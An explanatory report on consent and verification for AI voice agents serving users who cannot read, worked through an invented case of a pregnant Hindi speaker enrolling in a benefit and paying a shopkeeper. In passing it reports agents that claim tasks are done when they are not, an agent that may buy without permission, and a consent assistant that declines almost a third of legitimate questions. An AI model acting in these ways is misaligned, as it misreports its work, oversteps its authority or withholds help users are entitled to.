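# Consent and verification for AI agents serving users who cannot read their outputs

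## Users who cannot read and what their consent requires

An AI agent is a system that acts for its user as well as answering questions, for example by filling in a form, booking an appointment or sending money. It usually shows a screen asking for permission before it acts and leaves a written record, such as a receipt, afterward. Many people now use agents by speaking into a phone, and some of them cannot read what the agent writes. The permission screen and the receipt do little for these users, so they need another way to give real consent and find out what the agent did in their name.

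### Who the users are

The largest group is adults with low literacy, who cannot read or who read too poorly to use a form or a permission screen without help. UNESCO put the number of adults and young people without basic literacy at 739 million in 2024, according to UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, and UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026) still gives that figure. Two thirds of them are women, and most live in sub-Saharan Africa or in Central and Southern Asia. Those two regions have 84 literate women for every 100 literate men, compared with 93 worldwide, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*. Poor women are especially likely to be illiterate. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) notes that more than half of the poorest fifth of Indian women cannot read at all.

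The 739 million figure is a low estimate of the number of people who cannot read an agent's outputs, because the literacy test behind it is easy. Montoya's *SDG 4.6.2*, written for UNESCO's statistics institute, explains that people count as literate if they can read and write, with understanding, one short sentence about everyday life, and that some countries just ask people whether they can. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) cautions that such a rate does not show who could fill out a job application or follow health instructions.

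Many more people have difficulty with harder tests, including in rich countries. In the 2023 survey behind the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?*, 31% of adults scored at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy, and people at that level typically struggle to fill out basic forms. The 31% includes some who read adequately and are weak only with numbers, so it is not a direct substitute for the UNESCO figure. According to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), adults at Level 1 can find clearly marked information in a short text, while those below it understand short, simple sentences at best. Someone at Level 1 might manage a screen with a single question and two buttons, but probably not a page of terms.

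Users who cannot read may also struggle with other parts of using a phone. Medhi Thies (2014), in *User Interface Design for Low-literate and Novice Users*, reviewed a decade of field research, much of it from India, and described people who avoided their phones' complex functions. Many dialled every number from scratch because the contact list was too hard to use. People with low literacy also tended to have trouble finding things in multi-level menus, and people often used a device through someone else. A spoken conversation removes the need for menus, but a relative or shopkeeper may still operate the phone and hear everything the user says to the agent.

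An agent cannot write a record that users can check in their own language if that language has no standard written form. The record has to be in another language or provided as audio. Some of these users read a second language well, so this limits them little. Others do not read at all, so they belong both to this group and to the group of users who cannot read any language.

Some users can read, but not in the language the agent writes. In the OECD survey, 1.7% of respondents could not take the full assessment because of a language barrier and instead answered a short questionnaire in one of 43 languages. Of these, 91% were born abroad, and 31% had at least a post-secondary qualification. A good written translation would make the permission screen and the receipt readable for most people like these.

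Blind people may also need few changes. Screen readers, which speak the text on a display or send it to a braille device, let a practised user move through a page, reread a line and spell out a name letter by letter. Losing sight is different from losing the ability to read. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes Emma, who has no central vision and used a voice agent on a smartphone to read the newspaper. An agent for blind users can therefore still rely on text that works with their screen readers.

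A sighted user with low literacy gains nothing from the words on a screen, but she may do well with pictures. ThePrint's *‘Mujhe EMI bharna hai’* ("I want to pay my instalment") reports that the Indian bank Ujjivan built its app on that basis. A drawing of a woman handing cash to a loan officer stands for paying an instalment, and a speaker icon beside it plays the explanation aloud. The drawing is of no use to a blind customer. A screen reader would read the text aloud to a customer with low literacy, but she would still have to navigate a layout designed for people who can read.

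### How a voice agent works

The easiest design to understand is a chain of separate programs. Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text. A language model uses that text and the conversation so far to infer what the caller wants. The model then calls a tool, which is software that submits a form or starts a payment, and the tool returns a result. The model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. If the model works better in English than in the caller's language, machine translation can be added between the speech programs and the model, as *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes for farm advice by phone.

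In an ordinary app, writing protects the user at three points along this chain:

- After speech recognition, the transcript appears on the screen, and a user who said "fifty" and sees "fifteen" can correct it.
- Before the tool call, a prompt names the act and waits for permission.
- After the tool call, a receipt, message or entry in a list of transactions records what happened.

A voice agent can still produce text when the user has no screen. In a chained design, the system converts the caller's speech to text, writes a reply, and converts that reply to speech. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends this design for those who want to store the transcript or run checks on it before the agent replies. The developer can then read the whole transcript, but the caller, whose money or application is at stake, cannot.

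OpenAI also offers two designs that use less text between the user's speech and the spoken reply. In one, a single model takes in sound, decides what to do and answers in speech. In the other, a live model keeps the conversation going while a separate system does the reasoning and calls the tools, and the developer's application controls the permissions and business records. Working directly on sound avoids transcription errors and preserves the speaker's emphasis, but it also exposes the model to whatever the voice reveals about the speaker. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, played matched recordings of men and women to eight such models and asked which of two occupations or adjectives fitted the speaker. Several models chose according to gender stereotypes. In the worst case, the association between gender and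 occupation, on a scale where zero means none, was 0.23 when the model read a text with a typical male or female name attached and 0.63 when it heard a voice. The study tested how models describe speakers, not how they carry out requests, so it does not show that an agent would handle a woman's request worse. But a caller cannot hide her voice, and she is unlikely to know that it can affect how the model judges her.

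OpenAI advises developers to verify that spoken confirmations match completed actions. For a booking assistant, this means listening to the confirmation and then looking up whether the right appointment was saved. A caller who cannot read can hear the confirmation, but she usually has no way to look up the appointment.

### The parts of consent

Consent is a voluntary, revocable permission from someone who understands what she is permitting. It has five parts, and each can fail while the others hold:

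- **Disclosure:** someone tells the user what the agent will do, with what risks and what alternatives, before asking for permission.
- **Understanding:** the user grasps what she heard well enough to decide on it.
- **Voluntariness:** she is free to refuse, without pressure from a helper and without losing something she is owed.
- **Authorisation:** she gives the permission, and it covers this act and not some other.
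- **Withdrawal:** she can take the permission back, and knows how and until when.

Agents put the most strain on authorisation. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a single request can set off a cascade of smaller acts involving several services and other agents, with nobody watching. Asking users to approve each act would probably fail, because cookie banners have taught people to click without reading. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, the students sensibly gave the agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work, but wanted to confirm anything irreversible that other people would see. They regretted actions they had not authorised more than wrong output. These students could read every prompt, so it is an open question whether people who depend on the spoken word would set the same limits.

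The law addresses whether a user authorised an agent's action, but not whether she understood it. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) treats the user as delegating her own authority, and borrows from agency law the rule that a delegate who exceeds the authorisation commits a wrong. This rule protects her in principle. But under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for US states, a contract formed by an electronic agent binds the person using the agent even if she was unaware of the contract, as *Anumati* (2026) notes. A user can therefore be legally bound without having consented in the fuller sense above.

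A field test in India suggests that reminding users they can withdraw is less likely to drive them away than designers may fear. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) describes asking 315 married women in rural Uttar Pradesh and Bihar ten questions, some about menstruation and contraception, after they gave spoken consent in their preferred language. The women answered 46% of the questions on average when a volunteer read them from paper, and 74% when a plain voice agent asked them by phone. They answered 83% with an agent that spoke more slowly and respectfully and kept reminding them that they could skip a question or stop, and 89% with a version that used local dialect and small sounds of listening. Maurya changed several features at once and did not assign the women to the methods at random, so the rise cannot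 be attributed to the reminders, but they did not drive people away. The figures measure only answering, and a woman may answer every question without having understood what she agreed to at the start.

### Consent and verification

Verification means checking that the agent heard the user correctly before it acts, and that it did what was agreed afterwards. It is separate from consent, and either can fail without the other. A user may understand a payment and agree to it freely, only for the agent to send ten times the amount. Her consent was sound, but the agent's action did not match it. Or the agent may do exactly what she said when she did not know that the service charges a fee. The transaction would then pass every check, but her consent would still be defective.

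Software practitioners make a similar distinction when they use agents. In the interviews and survey of *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), they cared whether an action was allowed, but also whether it matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out later what had happened. They can open a log, but a caller who cannot read needs another source. The agent's own account is a poor one because an agent sometimes reports a task as done when it did not do it or did it wrongly, an error called a false completion. Remedying this requires an independent channel, a source of information about the action that the agent does not control.

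### A case: one call, two requests

In an invented example, Rekha is five months pregnant and cannot read. She calls a phone agent and asks it, in Hindi, to enrol her in a maternity benefit and to pay a shopkeeper "dhai sau", 250 rupees. "Dhai sau" literally means "two and a half hundred" and differs by only about a syllable from "do sau", 200. The enrolment form requires roughly the same details that Dalmia and colleagues had their maternal-health agent collect: her name, district and clinic, the month of her pregnancy, a phone number and the last four digits of her national ID.

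Before she agrees, Rekha must understand:

- that a machine is acting in her name, and which organisation runs it;
- that enrolling passes on her pregnancy and her ID digits, and to whom;
- that a wrong detail could delay the benefit or cost her the money;
- that she could enrol through a health worker instead;
- that the 250 rupees leave her account at once and may be hard to get back;
- that she can say yes to one request and no to the other, or stop, and at what point stopping no longer works.

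She must also be able to check:

- before the agent acts, that it has her name and the other answers right, that the amount is 250, and that the money is going to this shopkeeper and not to another of the same name;
- afterwards, that the benefit office holds a correct application, that the shopkeeper received 250 rupees once, and whom to call if either is wrong.

The payment is much easier to check than the enrolment, because the shopkeeper can tell her the same day whether it arrived. India already has a spoken payment service that covers some of the other checks she needs. ThePrint reports that the caller says the recipient's phone number and the amount, the bank calls back to confirm, and the caller types only the PIN. If the bank reads out the amount and the recipient, the call-back gives her a check that does not depend on the agent. The PIN shows who is authorising a payment, but not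 whether she knows which payment it is. She has no comparable check on the enrolment. If the agent entered the wrong month or the wrong clinic, the first sign may be money that fails to come months later, when she has no record of what she said.

### Four views and what divides them

Four views compete on how to meet these requirements.

1. **Say it aloud and ask for a yes.** The agent speaks what a screen would have shown, reads back the details and acts on a spoken confirmation.
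2. **Check understanding before acting.** The agent asks Rekha to explain in her own words what will happen, and explains again whatever she missed.
3. **Involve another person.** Someone she trusts, or an independent witness, hears the explanation with her and helps her check the result.
4. **Limit what the agent may do.** Caps on amounts, fixed recipients and time to cancel keep the damage small when consent or hearing fails.

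The disagreement is partly about values, such as how much privacy Rekha should give up for a helper's protection, but much of it depends on four questions of fact. The first is whether people understand an explanation when they hear it. If they mostly do, speaking the prompt aloud may be enough. The second is what a "yes", or a correct answer to a question, shows about the person who gives it. If people say yes out of politeness or repeat words they have not followed, both the spoken confirmation and the comprehension check are less reliable. The third is how accurately speech systems carry names, numbers and answers. Frequent errors would strengthen the case for limits, because even a perfect explanation does not help if the agent records the wrong number. The fourth is how a user can check what the agent did without relying on the agent's own report. If she cannot, she needs either a person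 who can check for her or an agent that cannot do much harm.

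## The first view: say it aloud and ask for a yes

On the first view, an agent can get real consent from someone who cannot read by saying aloud what a permission screen would have shown and waiting for a spoken yes. The first argument for this view is equal treatment. A customer who can read taps a button, and nobody quizzes her about the screen or asks her to bring a relative. Requiring either of Rekha would put a burden on her that other customers don't face, and the relative would learn that she is pregnant. A spoken question also works on any phone that can make a call.

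### Oral consent in research

Medical research offers a precedent for spoken consent, often with more at stake than a payment to a shopkeeper. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, accepts unwritten consent from people who cannot give it in writing, as long as it is witnessed and documented. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) also allows oral consent in its *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans* (2016), if the researcher or a witness certifies it at the time. Researchers should normally get a signature, however, and must justify any exception to an ethics committee.

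US federal rules are more specific. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR § 46.117* (2020), a researcher may read the whole consent form aloud before the participant signs it. Alternatively, the researcher may explain the study orally and have the participant sign a short form, which only confirms that the explanation took place. An ethics board must approve a written summary of the explanation beforehand, the key information must come first, and a witness must attend. The board can also waive the signature altogether in three situations:

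- The form would be the only record linking the participant to the study, and the main risk is a breach of confidentiality.
- The study carries minimal risk and includes no procedure that normally requires written consent outside research.
- The participants belong to a community where people do not usually sign forms, the risk is minimal, and the researcher has another suitable way to document consent.

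Rekha's two requests would need different kinds of consent under the test of what normally requires written consent. Nobody signs a form to pay a shopkeeper 250 rupees, so a spoken yes would be enough. People usually sign an application for a benefit, so the enrolment would need something closer to the short form, with approved wording and a witness.

Researchers also choose oral consent for reasons other than illiteracy. *Multidimensional Measurement of Household Water Poverty in a Mumbai Slum* used it instead of thumbprints because residents who were willing to take part still hesitated to give a thumbprint, which they associated with government bureaucracy. *The Plasma Mobile, ‘A gift from heaven’*, a study in Guinea of how people saw an Ebola trial, used oral consent out of concern that a signature would make the interview formal and reduce trust. *These children can become independent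 thanks to artificial intelligence!* used recorded oral consent with trainee teachers, who could have read a form, to spare them the paperwork.

A recording often replaces the signature. In *Strengthening capacity in hospitals to reduce perinatal morbidity and mortality*, Abejirinde, Castellano Pleguezuelo and colleagues (2022) planned interviews in Benin, Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda. If a participant preferred oral consent, she or the researcher would read the consent paragraph aloud on tape. The interview required that recording, but she could refuse to have the rest recorded. The consent recording in *Antibiotics and activity spaces* is fuller. It includes the fieldworker reading the whole script and the respondent then stating her consent, her name and the date, so anyone who listens later can hear the explanation as well as the answer.

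Two smaller practices would also suit a phone agent. In Cameroon, researchers for *Decolonizing healthcare* asked separately for permission to interview and permission to record, so that people who disliked recording could still take part. In Mexico, the lead researcher for *Perceptions and Experiences of Human Papillomavirus (HPV) Infection and Testing* read aloud a card telling women whom to call with questions or complaints.

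A voice agent could do all of this, since it already handles the call as sound. But the precedent supports the first view less than it first appears to, because a committee that accepts a spoken yes in place of a signature still requires researchers to check understanding. Under the CIOMS guidelines, researchers may seek consent only after ascertaining that the person adequately understands the material facts, and they must not reduce the explanation to a "ritual recitation" of a document. A defender of the first view can answer that paying a shopkeeper is not a drug trial, and that ordinary commerce demands no such check of anyone. That answer works well for the payment but is weaker for the enrolment, where Rekha hands over health information and may lose months of benefit through a mistake.

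An agent's wording is also harder to approve in advance. An ethics board knows what a researcher will say, but a language model may word each explanation differently and leave out a risk. The developer can prevent this by giving the agent fixed text for the essential points and letting it improvise only to answer the user's questions.

### Which acts agents confirm

The main developers already have their agents ask before consequential acts, though mostly in writing. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes an agent that works on websites through a remote browser. The agent asks in the chat before any act that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal or account commitment, such as a payment or a booking. Permission to visit a website is separate, and the agent still asks before these acts after the user has given it.

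According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent aims to ask before it submits a web form, sends a message, schedules an event or changes the user's data. It may hand the final step back to the user when making a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* prohibits the agent from making purchases or handling sensitive card or ID data, even with the user's permission. In every mode, the agent must also get explicit permission before entering potentially sensitive information into a website.

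These protections assume a user who can read. With Google's agent, Rekha might have to finish the payment herself, on a page she cannot read. With Anthropic's agent, she could not make the payment at all, and she might be unable to enrol either, because enrolment involves her ID digits. OpenAI advises users to check website addresses, screenshots and confirmation requests, but the first two would not help her. Turning the confirmation request into speech would be the easy part of adapting these products, because the developer would also need a spoken substitute for each point where the user has to look at the page or take over.

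Asking first also does not guarantee that the agent will do only what the user approved. Google warns that its agent may complete a purchase without permission or put the wrong quantity in the cart.

Amazon's Alexa is closer to what Rekha needs, because customers already buy things by speaking to it. According to Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa*, a customer can set a four-digit code to confirm purchases, but only through several menus in the Alexa app. The record is again written, since the service provider sends a confirmation email after an order or booking, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes an Auto-Buy feature that buys an item automatically once its price falls to a target, so the customer's yes may come long before the purchase.

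### Explicit and implicit confirmation

A voice agent can confirm a request in two ways. With explicit confirmation, it asks a question, such as "Shall I pay 250 rupees to Ramesh?", and does nothing until the user answers. With implicit confirmation, it repeats what it heard and carries on unless the user objects: "Paying 250 rupees to Ramesh. What else can I do for you?"

Implicit confirmation is faster, but it treats silence as agreement. Rekha may be silent because a bus was passing, she missed the number, or she thinks it rude to interrupt. Implicit confirmation is therefore unsuitable for moving money or submitting a form. It works better while the agent is still collecting details. If Rekha has given her district as Sitapur, the agent can ask, "And which clinic in Sitapur do you go to?" She can then correct the district without having to answer a separate question about it.

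Making every confirmation explicit has a drawback too. The enrolment form needs six answers, and asking Rekha for a separate yes to each could teach her to agree automatically, as cookie banners do. A sensible approach is for the agent to confirm each detail implicitly as it comes up, read them all back at the end, and then ask explicitly whether to submit the form.

Repeating "dhai sau" would do little for a listener who confuses it with "do sau", so in the explicit question the agent can instead say "do sau pachaas" (two hundred fifty), which differs from "do sau" by a whole word. Each question should cover only one act, so that Rekha can agree to the payment and refuse the enrolment. If the recipient, the amount or a fee changes after she agrees, the agent needs to ask again, just as the CIOMS guidelines require researchers to renew consent after a substantive change.

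### Saying that a machine is acting

The user also needs to know that she is dealing with a machine. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) argues that patients have a right to know when an autonomous system is making a medical decision about them, to refuse it and to ask for a human review. It treats this as an extension of ordinary informed consent, which already covers the methods a doctor uses on a patient. In tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, for example, software may classify a chest X-ray with no radiologist reviewing the result. According to the paper, nobody tells the patients that an AI system analysed their X-rays or gives them a formal way to have a person check. The paper also notes that no one has systematically studied how patients in the region understand such systems, so the case for disclosure rests on principle rather than on evidence from patients.

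The Indian phone survey described earlier shows why a developer might leave this out. Maurya did not tell the women, or the community health workers who helped design the agent, that the voice was an AI, out of concern that people with little experience of AI might need extra training to make sense of the information. Maurya acknowledges the omission as a limitation for informed consent. The concern is reasonable if disclosure means explaining how a language model works, but Rekha only needs to know that she is talking to a computer program and not a person, which organisation runs it, and that it can mishear her. She can act on those facts by speaking more carefully or asking for a human.

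India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires an organisation seeking consent to give notice of what data it wants and why, and to let people read that notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution's Eighth Schedule. The Act neither requires nor prohibits a spoken notice. A company could therefore offer Rekha a written notice in Hindi, which she speaks but cannot read, and still meet the language requirement.

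### When to speak, in whose voice and for how long

An outside company's Alexa app needs the customer's permission to take her name or location from her Amazon account, but it can ask her for personal details in conversation without a separate permission step. Sabir, S.B. and colleagues designed notices for these requests in *Privacy by Voice* (2026). They interviewed 21 Alexa users, built 20 versions of a spoken or partly spoken notice, and had 160 people rate versions after watching recorded interactions.

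The voice and timing of the notice influenced the ratings most. People preferred an interactive spoken notice in Alexa's default voice, played before the app asked for the information. The timing makes sense, because a warning after Rekha has said her ID digits is too late. But the participants were US residents who already used voice assistants, and they rated the notices by how much they liked them. The ratings do not show which notice people understood best, or whether callers like Rekha would prefer the same one.

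People can also like a notice that does not protect them. Seymour (2023), in *Can You Meaningfully Consent in Eight Seconds?*, summarises work with Mark Coté and Jose Such on how voice assistants ask for consent. One of their complaints is that a listener cannot tell whether the trusted assistant or an outside company's app is speaking. If both use the default voice, the notice people preferred would not solve this problem. The assistant could keep its familiar voice for notices and require outside apps to use another, or play a distinctive sound before any request for permission.

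The main objection is that a spoken request gives people too little time to decide. Most assistants wait about eight seconds for an answer and then ask again. Someone reading a permission screen can take as long as she likes, and the CIOMS guidelines give research participants as much time as they need, including time to consult their families. Seymour recommends letting users adjust the wait, but also argues that the rhythm of conversation creates urgency that a longer timeout would not remove. A caller may say yes just to end an uncomfortable silence.

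This objection is serious, but it applies mainly to consent that must be given in a single exchange. The agent can offer to call back the next day, keep the unfinished application until then and treat silence as a no. That would suit the enrolment, which can usually wait a day. The payment may be more urgent, but it is simple enough to decide quickly.

Withdrawal is harder to fix within the call. Seymour found that users could grant an app permission by voice but had no voice command to take it back. For someone who cannot use the companion app, that permission is effectively permanent. India's data protection act requires that withdrawing consent be about as easy as giving it, so users who give permission by voice should be able to revoke it the same way. But no voice command can recover money that has already reached Ramesh, so that warning has to come before the payment.

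### Whether a warm voice buys agreement

The survey of 315 women, 82% of whom had at most a primary education, offers some of the best field evidence that a spoken agent can work for people with little schooling. The women answered 89% of the questions with the most adapted voice agent, against 46% on paper. Maurya had local volunteers consult community health workers, who chose the forms of address and picked the agent's voice from five candidates. The resulting agent had a familiar-sounding woman's voice, used respectful kinship terms, and murmured "ji" or "hmm" as the respondent spoke.

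Maurya did not assign the methods to volunteers at random. Each of the 21 volunteers used one method with 15 women, so differences between methods are mixed with differences between volunteers and villages. Volunteers using the same method got similar results, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. Completion also does not measure consent.

A voice that makes people comfortable may also make them compliant. A woman who keeps answering because the caller sounds like a kind older sister might say yes for the same reason when that voice asks to send her money. Maurya notes that further work must establish whether the gains reflect real engagement or acquiescence.

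The best reply is that the warmest features may have had little effect. Adding the matched voice, kinship terms and murmurs to the slower agent that gave reminders raised completion only from 83% to 89%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.47). The significant gains came with the earlier moves from text to voice and then to the version with reminders. The women also did not go along with everything. Across all the methods, only 86 of the 315 answered the last question, about who decides whether they will have another child.

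This reply weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because the version with the reminders was also gentler in tone, and refusing an intimate question is different from contradicting a friendly voice about a payment. A direct test would have a warm agent and a flat one each read back a wrong amount, and count how many listeners correct each one. Until someone runs that test, a developer can at least make refusing as comfortable as agreeing by having the agent say, in the same friendly tone, that either answer is fine.

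### Rekha's call

Under this approach, Rekha's call begins with a fixed statement in Hindi. The agent says it is a computer program, names the organisation that runs it and warns that it can mishear. It asks if it may record her decisions and tells her it will help even if she says no.

The agent starts with the payment. It finds Ramesh among the people she has paid before, says his name, his shop and the last digits of his phone number, and gives the amount as "do sau pachaas". It explains that the money will leave her account at once and may be hard to get back. Then it asks, "Shall I pay 250 rupees to Ramesh?" If she says nothing, it asks once more, and if she still doesn't answer, it drops the payment.

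Before asking the user about her pregnancy, the agent tells her that the benefit office will receive her health details and the last four digits of her ID. It explains that a mistake could delay the money or make her lose the benefit, that a health worker could enrol her instead, and that she can stop at any time before it submits the form. If she agrees to continue, it collects the six answers, reads them all back and asks whether to submit the form now or call her again tomorrow.

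At the end, the agent reads out a number she can call to complain or to hear the recording. She can use the recording without reading, although the organisation that runs the agent also controls it. It would preserve the explanation and her two answers, but it would sound the same if she had misunderstood the explanation and said yes anyway.

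## The second view: check understanding before acting

When Rekha says yes, the agent learns that she agrees, but not what she thinks she is agreeing to. Supporters of the second view want the agent to find out before it acts. Suppose she believes that enrolling reserves her a hospital bed. Then she has permitted the agent only to reserve a bed, and if it sends her health details to a benefit office, it does so without her permission, however freely she said yes.

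The first view relies on equal treatment, but equal treatment can also support checking. A customer who taps a button could have reread the screen or shown it to a friend, whereas Rekha hears each sentence once. Asking what she understood gives her a second chance at the explanation, which readers already have. An agent also has time to ask because, unlike a clinician, it has no patients waiting.

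### Where the idea comes from

The method comes from clinics, where staff call it teach-back. The patient says in her own words what she has just heard, and the clinician explains again whatever she missed. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, publishes instructions for it and advises clinics to require it as part of informed consent. According to AHRQ, three US healthcare quality organisations, the National Quality Forum, the Joint Commission and the Leapfrog Group, also recommend it for consent discussions. *Teach-back*, a systematic review, reported benefits in 95% of the studies it covered, though most measured learning straight after the explanation.

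Medical researchers have a similar problem with harder material, such as placebos and random assignment. Some HIV and malaria trials test volunteers' understanding before enrolling them. *Understood Consent Versus Informed Consent*, a paper on research with children, argues that "understood consent" should be the goal, because a signed form doesn't show how researchers obtained the signature. It cites a survey in which one in seven trial participants said nobody from the research team had gone through the form with them.

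US research rules require researchers to present information in a way that helps people understand it, as the Food and Drug Administration noted in draft guidance in 2024. But a listener can still misunderstand a clear presentation, and researchers often don't find out. In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 88% of research staff said they confirmed that participants had understood, but most did so by asking if there were any questions, and someone who has misunderstood may not have any. Only 35% used teach-back, in which participants explain the information in their own words.

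### Teach-back step by step

For a voice agent, the procedure would run as follows:

1. Explain one point, such as who will receive the form, and stop there.
2. Ask the user to say it back in her own words.
3. Compare her answer with a list of required points, which the developer wrote before any call took place.
4. Explain whatever she missed in a different way, with a new word or an example.
5. Ask again.
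6. After a set number of failures, stop and leave the act undone, or send her to someone who can help.

AHRQ tells staff that they are checking how well they explained something, not testing the patient, and suggests opening with "I want to make sure I explained things clearly." This wording spares the listener some shame, which could otherwise lead a woman who never went to school to pretend she understands or hang up. It is also fair, because the agent chose the words of the explanation. Staff should avoid "Do you understand?" because patients are likely to say yes whether they do or not.

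Another problem is an answer that repeats the explanation word for word. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) gives a rule for handling this with physics students. If an answer sounds like a textbook, the agent asks the student to say it again without physics terms. It does this at most twice in a conversation and never accuses the student of copying. Rekha's agent could ask her how she would explain the enrolment to a friend.

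Sometimes it is better to have Rekha do something than describe it. AHRQ notes that many patients who correctly say how much medicine to take still make mistakes when asked to show the dose. The agent could likewise have her try out the word that cancels a request before there is a real request to cancel.

*With group antenatal care, pregnant women know they are not alone* (Zielinski, Kukula and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in Ghana that combined teach-back with oral consent. Many of the women the researchers wanted to recruit could not read. Research assistants read the consent document aloud to each woman in her own language, then asked her questions about it and invited hers until the information was clear. A member of the health facility's staff signed to confirm that they had been present, that the woman's questions had been answered and that she had agreed voluntarily. This signature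 recorded how the researchers obtained consent, which a thumbprint would not have done.

There is also a precedent for doing this by phone. Staff in the trial behind *Engaging English- and Spanish-speaking older adults with and without possible cognitive impairment* read the form aloud by phone, by video or in person, repeat the teaching until the person understands, and take verbal consent without a signature. But the participants have a copy of the form, which would be of little use to Rekha.

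### Rekha's enrolment

The agent might tell Rekha in Hindi that it can do her *panjikaran* (registration) for the maternity money, and that it will send a form with her details. It then says, "I want to be sure I explained that well. How would you tell a friend what I'm going to do?" Rekha says, "You'll put my name down at the clinic, so they'll keep a place for me when the baby comes."

She knows what a registration is, but she is thinking of the wrong register. Her answer contradicts the agent's list, where the form goes to the benefit office, so the agent stops using the word. "I chose a confusing word. I won't be talking to the clinic. I'll ask a government office to send you money, and I'll have to tell them you're pregnant. What will I do, and what is left for you to do?" Rekha answers, "You ask the office for my money. I have to see about the clinic myself."

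If the agent had acted on her yes alone, it would have sent an accurate form and left her believing she had a place at the clinic. Reading back her name, her district and the month of her pregnancy would not have exposed her misunderstanding, because every detail was correct.

The developer can use one model to talk to Rekha and a second to mark her answers. The second model receives only the required point and her answer, and marks the answer correct, partly correct or wrong. Ordinary program code keeps the form locked until every point has passed, so the model talking to her cannot submit it early. The marking model may still be too lenient and pass answers that show she has misunderstood, which defeats the purpose of the check. It may also mark too strictly or misinterpret her dialect, so that she has to explain again something she already knows.

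### Quizzes, checklists and pass marks

Research trials use other tests besides teach-back. MacQueen, Chen and colleagues adapted two of them for a mock HIV-prevention trial in Tanzania, whose consent form was 4,705 words long in English (*Comparison of Closed-Ended, Open-Ended, and Perceived Informed Consent Comprehension Measures*, 2014). One was a true/false quiz from an HIV vaccine trial in Bangkok, with statements such as "Everyone receives a drug in the pill", which is false. The other was an open-ended checklist from a trial of a microbicide (a product to prevent HIV infection), which covered the same topics with questions such as "What are the risks of being in this study?" The interviewer compared the answers with a list of required points. The whole assessment had 39 such points.

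A true/false quiz is easy to mark, even when people answer by phone keypad. But in *A mixed-methods assessment of understanding (AoU) tool for AIDS vaccine trials*, Lindegger, Quayle and colleagues (2012) warn that it can be difficult for people with little schooling or no experience of tests, and recommend mixing closed and open questions. Reading isn't the obstacle, since researchers can ask the questions aloud, and a Gambian trial used a recorded audio questionnaire.

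Quizzes need a pass mark. A tuberculosis-prevention trial in Botswana required 16 correct answers out of 20 (Chaisson, Kass and colleagues, 2011, *Repeated Assessments of Informed Consent Comprehension among HIV-Infected Participants*). People who failed discussed the study with a nurse and tried once more. A Kenyan study also allowed two attempts and offered the consent form only to those who got at least 8 of 10 right (*Reported willingness to participate in a hypothetical HIV vaccine trial*).

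The number of questions matters as much as the percentage required to pass. Someone guessing at random on true/false questions would get at least 16 out of 20 right less than 1% of the time, but at least 8 out of 10 about 5% of the time. With three questions, roughly as many as a caller might tolerate, they would get them all right one time in eight. A short phone check therefore needs open questions, which are much harder to guess.

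A total score can also hide mistakes on important points. With a pass mark of 16, a volunteer could miss four questions about risk and still enrol. In Botswana, most people knew what the trial was for, but between 23% and 56% gave wrong answers to questions about placebos, risks and keeping to the treatment. Requiring Rekha to get every point right on a short list before she enrols would protect her better than a percentage.

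Researchers can also test people's understanding on a later day. In *Optimising informed consent for participants in a randomised controlled trial* (2018), Ditai, Kanyago and colleagues visited 30 pregnant women in rural Uganda about two days after the women had agreed to join a trial of a hand gel. All 30 remembered what the gel contained, but only 20 knew whom to notify after giving birth. This suggests asking people what they will have to do, as well as what they heard.

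The Botswana trial repeated its quiz every six months, though for some participants the first repeat came about two years after enrolment. The pass rate fell from 80% on the first attempt at enrolment to 63% on the next quiz, then rose to 72% and 76%. People who failed a later quiz stayed in the trial, and nurses went over the material with them again. An agent with continuing permission could do the same by occasionally asking the user what she thinks it is doing for her.

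### What language models have done so far

Chatbots rarely check understanding unless someone designs them to. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* examined explanations of common cancer operations and found that only one output, from ChatGPT, tried to gauge the user's understanding. *DischargeSim* (2025) notes that systems built on language models seldom include teach-back.

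There is better evidence that they can explain. Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI*, reviewed 33 studies and found five in which AI took part in the consent conversation. In one trial, patients who asked GPT-3 about coronary angiography, an imaging test of the heart's arteries, understood the test's risks better than patients who got the usual explanation from a doctor. In another, men considering a vasectomy talked to ChatGPT before their appointment. Their consultations averaged 7.7 minutes, compared with 10.6 for the other men, and clinicians rated their understanding at 8.8, compared with 6.7. However, those ratings are clinicians' impressions, and teach-back exists because such impressions can be wrong.

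Answering questions safely is harder. In *RESPECT*, Giorgi, Ryan and Kim (2026) built an assistant that answers from a study's approved documents and should decline some questions, such as a request for advice on whether to take part. It declined 97% of the 100 questions it should have declined, but answered only 69% of 36 legitimate ones. GPT-4, prompted directly with the consent document, answered all the legitimate questions and declined 90% of the others. Giorgi and colleagues suggest balancing caution against helpfulness according to the study's risk. They have not yet tested the assistant with research participants. If an agent declined almost a third of Rekha's legitimate questions, she would have to guess the answers, because she has no leaflet to consult instead.

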